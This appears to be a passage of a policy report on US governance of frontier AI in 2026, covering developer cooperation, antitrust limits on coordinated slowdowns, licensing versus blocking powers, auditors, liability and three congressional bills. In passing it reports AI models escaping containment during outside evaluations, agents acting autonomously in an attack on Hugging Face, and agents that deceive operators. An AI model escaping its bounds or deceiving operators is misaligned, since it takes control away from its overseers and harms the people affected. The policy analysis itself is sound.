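The events of 2026 suggest that government contracts explain only part of developers' cooperation. Anthropic risked its Pentagon contract to keep two limits on military use. It then briefed agencies about Mythos Preview while it was suing the Pentagon, so it can't have been briefing them just to protect a defence contract.

Fear of a sudden order probably explains more of developers' cooperation. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. But fear is a flawed incentive because cooperation may not protect a developer. Anthropic said it had kept the government informed before releasing Fable 5, and it still received the order. Another developer might conclude that what it tells the government won't affect what the government does.

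Developers also get useful help from the government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists federal resources that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing environments. Anthropic, for example, could not have run the tests of Mythos on classified systems by itself. Cooperation may also give a company a say in future rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

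Reputation also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company wanted to make confident claims about safety so that people "don't have a bunch of anxiety".

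This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will give up something valuable without an order. It is hard to attribute this to reputation alone, though, because OpenAI was also facing an FTC inquiry and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Microsoft and Amazon refused to sign the accord without any obvious damage to their reputations. Refusing to sign is also poor evidence that a company won't cooperate, since Microsoft already had its testing agreement with CAISI.

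### Why they might stop

Cooperation takes time, and OpenAI accepted a 13-day delay to GPT-5.6. A company can tolerate such a delay when it expects to keep its lead, but it would be harder to accept if a competitor were about to release something better.

Some of those competitors will never join. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 was offline. This probably did little damage to American developers, because its model was about four months behind in cyber capability. If Chinese models caught up, though, every week of voluntary delay would hurt an American developer more and protect the public less.

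The risk that government testers could leak model weights has not yet been a strong reason for developers to refuse access, because neither the intrusion into Mythos Preview nor the escapes of OpenAI models during outside evaluations involved a known theft of weights from a government tester. A single such theft could quickly make developers less willing to grant access.

### Can competitors agree to be careful?

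The problem of rivals would be easier to solve if developers could agree to slow down, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back products looks a lot like a cartel, whatever its motive.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must offer facts suggesting that competitors agreed, since companies often act alike for their own reasons.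 Antitrust law also generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation, even when they ask jointly.

Eleven days later, all four companies signed the White House accord, a written agreement between competitors. It probably carries little antitrust risk as it stands, because it covers controls and audits and doesn't limit what the companies may build or sell. Courts usually judge shared safety standards by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. The risk would grow if the companies used their regular meetings to agree not to release models above some level of capability.

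Trump's signature would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials knew of and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval was no defence, because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant immunity. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may be unlikely to sue over the accord because he attended both the signing and the December meeting. Private plaintiffs can still sue and claim triple damages.

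Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about most of what governments now ask for, because a developer doesn't need permission to test its own model, brief an agency or fix a jailbreak. Some joint work, such as the proposed scale for jailbreak severity, has also gone ahead without a waiver. Amodei's request makes more sense for an agreement about the pace of development, which no company can achieve alone.

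The government may already have a limited way to protect AI developers from antitrust claims if they coordinate a slowdown. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when he finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials would have to supervise the talks, which would also help stop the companies from discussing prices. Trump is unlikely to use it for a slowdown, though, because he promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

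Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warnings. It would do little to reassure companies that want to agree with each other to stop training, because courts don't have to follow it.

### Is a voluntary system good enough?

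The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for frontier models until August 2026. The accord's signatories responded to the summer's hacking incidents within a few months. Voluntary terms are also easier to change when a new danger appears. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

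Officials can also learn more from a cooperative relationship than from a hostile one, because a company that expects a penalty may answer only the questions it has to.

Speed is a weaker argument for voluntary commitments in 2026 than it was in 2023. The companies signed the accord over one lunch, but they were already taking or had previously promised some of its measures, as Rugaber and colleagues noted. Three years should have been long enough to learn which of those measures work and write them into law. Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump at the signing, said that the House's earlier AI proposals were obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". That explains why there is no statute, but it doesn't make self-policing more reliable.

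The voluntary system has also been hard for outsiders to inspect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" after the White House withheld its framework for testing models, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The accord is public, but it lets the president decide whether to enforce a company's commitments, and his relations with the signatories differ. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, while Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. This doesn't prove that he would enforce the accord unfairly, but a law with published criteria would give people less reason to suspect it.

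Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants regulation and strong legal liability instead. A class action over the Hugging Face attack is already testing liability. Duball reported that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. If they win, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its agents, whether or not it signed anything at the White House. But liability works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for, and it would do much less to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

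## Who should have the final say over release?

Victims can sue only after the harm, and most people now writing AI bills in Washington want someone to be able to act before it, but they disagree about who. Developers could continue to decide, provided they keep the government informed. Each release could require approval from a government body. The government could set standards and leave outside auditors to check that developers meet them. Or courts could make developers pay for harm afterwards.

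Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in two weeks. Its testers find that the model can take over the control systems of water utilities with almost no human help. Customers are waiting, and a rival is about to release something similar.

### Leaving the decision with the developer

The Trump administration has publicly defended this position. Its 2025 AI Action Plan left release up to the developer, and a White House official repeated the point about GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The developer knows the most about a model because it has the model itself, the test results and the people who built it. It can also postpone a launch in an afternoon, without first explaining the problem to an agency. Leaving the decision to the developer also prevents officials from holding up a model because they dislike the company.

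A House bill of June 25, 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities to the government, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That requirement could cover the water-utility finding, which California's law probably doesn't cover because the model has not yet hurt anyone.

In the example, officials would have two weeks after the briefing to warn the utilities, and the developer would decide whether to launch. If it withheld the model, it would give up a planned launch and perhaps its lead, unlike Anthropic when it withheld Mythos Preview. If it launched anyway, officials could only object or use an existing power such as export controls.

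### Requiring the government's approval

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models need approval before release. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake with AI. His bill goes a good deal further than the independent monitors inside AI companies that he called one of the most promising suggestions at the time.

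The argument for requiring government approval is that the people who bear the risk, such as those who might lose their water, have no say in the launch. An elected government answers to them, but the company doesn't.

Approval also differs from a power to block. If officials can only block, the model is released unless they act in time, whereas an approval requirement delays the launch until they have finished. Testers could then take as long as they needed to measure the capability and check the safeguards, regardless of the developer's two-week deadline, but harmless models would have to wait for approval too.

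Some lawmakers prefer to give the government the power to block models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government a similar power and override state AI laws.

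### The case against licensing

President Trump's adviser David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause in the June 2 order that disclaims mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Sacks also secured the shorter 30-day testing window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness.

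Competitiveness is a fair concern, because an American licence would delay American developers but not their Chinese competitors. It matters less for the water-utility model, since the country would lose little if that model were released a month late. Delaying harmless models would do more damage, so a licensing law would need a threshold that few models cross. Licensing also favours companies rich enough to wait, which is a problem for anyone who worries about a handful of firms controlling AI.

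The administration's objection to licensing is less convincing because officials have been involved in release decisions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that Trump already runs the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. That overstates the government's legal power, since the June framework lets a developer refuse, but it reasonably describes what happened to GPT-5.6.

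Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the unpublished framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that wants Britain's AI Security Institute to test its model needs to know whether the framework allows that. A licensing statute would at least give companies published criteria and a decision they could challenge in court.

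### Government standards and outside auditors

Under other proposals, a government body decides how much risk is acceptable, and private specialists check whether developers stay within it. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, calls the specialists independent verification organisations.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom contributor, argues that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". It compares independent verification to a crash test, with CAISI, national security agencies and others setting the acceptable level of risk. The comparison is a good argument for testing the product as well as the company's paperwork. But a crash test can repeat the same collision for every design, while a model's abilities depend on its tools and how long it can reason. Some users also look for requests that the testers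 didn't try.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Under that version, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it, and an auditor would certify that each large developer was following its own framework. FAI liked that Congress would not write detailed technical standards into law, where they might soon go out of date, and that the Commerce Department would step in only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

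Several groups want government to keep a larger role. In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others signed a letter asking Senate leaders for binding, government-written standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

Under a system of standards and audits, whether the water-utility model was released would depend largely on rules written before anyone found the problem. If the developer's framework forbade release until the safeguards had passed a particular test, launching on time would mean breaking its own rules in front of an auditor. If the framework only promised "appropriate" precautions, the developer could launch and the auditor might find nothing wrong.

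### Courts and liability

Liability doesn't require officials to predict what a model will do. The developer, which has the best information, pays for harm it causes and should have prevented. Alex Pascal of Harvard wants strong liability alongside regulation.

The developer in the example could launch on schedule. If criminals then used its model to shut off a city's water, the test results from two weeks before launch would be the victims' best evidence. A company lawyer who understood that would probably advise a delay. But the same lawyer might advise the testers to test less thoroughly next time, or to write less down. The victims could also lose in court, since courts are reluctant to blame a company that runs a general service for what its users do with it.

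Lawmakers have proposed ways to make such cases easier to win. The Senate negotiators' draft that Stan described would give AI companies a duty of care, generally a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This provision fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but it fits the water-utility case less well if a criminal directs the model, unless "unintended" means unintended by the developer.

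### The three bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
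| Stage | Revision of a July bill | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; in the July version, larger ones had more duties | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Main duty before release | In the July version, safety frameworks and transparency reports | Get approval | Meet government safety standards and undergo testing |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
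| Power to block | Yes | Yes, including by refusing approval | Yes, for the Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its first version had more Republican support than the revision. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced that version with Trahan and four colleagues from both parties on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

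The July version set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident required no harm, as the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so officials would have heard about some near misses.

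Another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that Commerce could have suspended or restricted a model even inside the company. The July version limited these emergency orders to imminent catastrophic risks, which the U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the California and New York laws. A model that could cut off water to several cities might meet that test, especially if its launch were two weeks away. Government lawyers would still have to show that the danger was imminent even though no one outside the company had used the model.

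The July bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's revision and the other two bills leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call this a "remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable.

The MONITOR Act gives the regulator the firmest control over release, but control at that stage may come too late. Several of OpenAI's models got beyond their intended boundaries during testing in 2026, before the company would have applied for a licence. The SAFE AI Act addresses this more directly by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

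The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow and how much of its research a company automates. Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other bill gives a government body as much influence over what a developer builds, as opposed to what it releases. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

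The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Senator Maria Cantwell's views may then matter more than any of the drafts. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could return as its chair when her party takes control of the Senate.

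Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a six-point framework that Cantwell published in October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. Models with dangerous capabilities would get closer review. Cantwell left enforcement for later negotiation, though an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill under which NIST's AI centre would develop only voluntary testing standards.

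### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for federal rules. Anthropic wants the rules to apply equally to all developers, which is understandable because the Commerce Department singled it out in June.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, is meant to prevent a repeat. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to ask a federal court to block a model and make a detailed case that it was dangerous. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

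Calvin is right about that imbalance. A hearing before a judge is a reasonable response to an order that gave Anthropic no hearing, but the judge should weigh both kinds of harm. In the water-utility case, Commerce would have to understand the model, write its case and persuade a court within two weeks. It might manage this if the developer cooperated, but a developer determined to launch would have little reason to cooperate.

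The draft had weaknesses beyond the court process. It required outside evaluation, but evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define a safe model. It would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim found improvements over the July FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would revise the draft. The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had called the language on state laws "not precise enough".

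OpenAI has put more emphasis on a stronger CAISI, alongside mandatory national requirements. A stronger CAISI would suit OpenAI, which already has a testing agreement with it and employees who know its staff, but it would also help the public if it meant better tests. OpenAI has been less keen on letting officials control access, as its objections to the limited release of GPT-5.6 showed.

### Who would decide well?

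Developers start with the most technical knowledge, and an outside body needs access and skilled staff to catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can do this. CAISI would struggle to keep evaluators inside several companies at once on its present budget, so it would need far more money for the SAFE AI Act to work as its sponsors intend.

A Democratic committee aide suggested to Roll Call that government specialists could test whether a model helps design biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers could examine agents that deceive their operators or escape. This division is sensible because private researchers can study deception without classified knowledge. Judges are the worst placed to assess a model themselves, which is another reason to doubt Anthropic's "without deference" rule.

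Everyone who might decide has a conflict of interest. The developer wants to sell its model. An auditor wants the developer to hire it again, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verification organisations remained independent of the AI industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares this to lessons from finance. The comparison fits the question of who pays the auditor, but financial auditors check against long-established accounting rules, while AI evaluators are still working out their methods.

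Government has a conflict of interest too. An intelligence agency might want to use the water-utility capability against an adversary, and so prefer that the developer not train it out of the model. The agency that decides on release should therefore be separate from the agencies that want to use the model.

The most serious objection to giving government the final say is that officials could misuse it for political ends, and the Anthropic disputes make this hard to dismiss. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, led by a secretary who signed the June letter and whom the president can fire at will. Published criteria and a quick hearing before a judge would help. With published criteria, a company that failed could point to a rival that passed with the same results. These protections work better against a blocking order than against a licensing system, because a hostile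 regulator can withhold a licence by delaying, which leaves the company no decision to challenge.

Requiring approval therefore gives more protection against a dangerous model, but less against a dangerous official, than a power to block does. For most models a power to block seems better, provided officials learn about a capability early enough to block the release. Evaluators inside the company could learn of the water-utility finding the day the testers made it. Commerce could then block the launch for a few weeks, and a judge would decide whether there was good reason to extend the block.

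Open-weight models need different treatment, because an order blocking release is too late once the weights are published. If such a model might have a severe cyber capability, requiring approval before release is worth the delay and some of the political risk.
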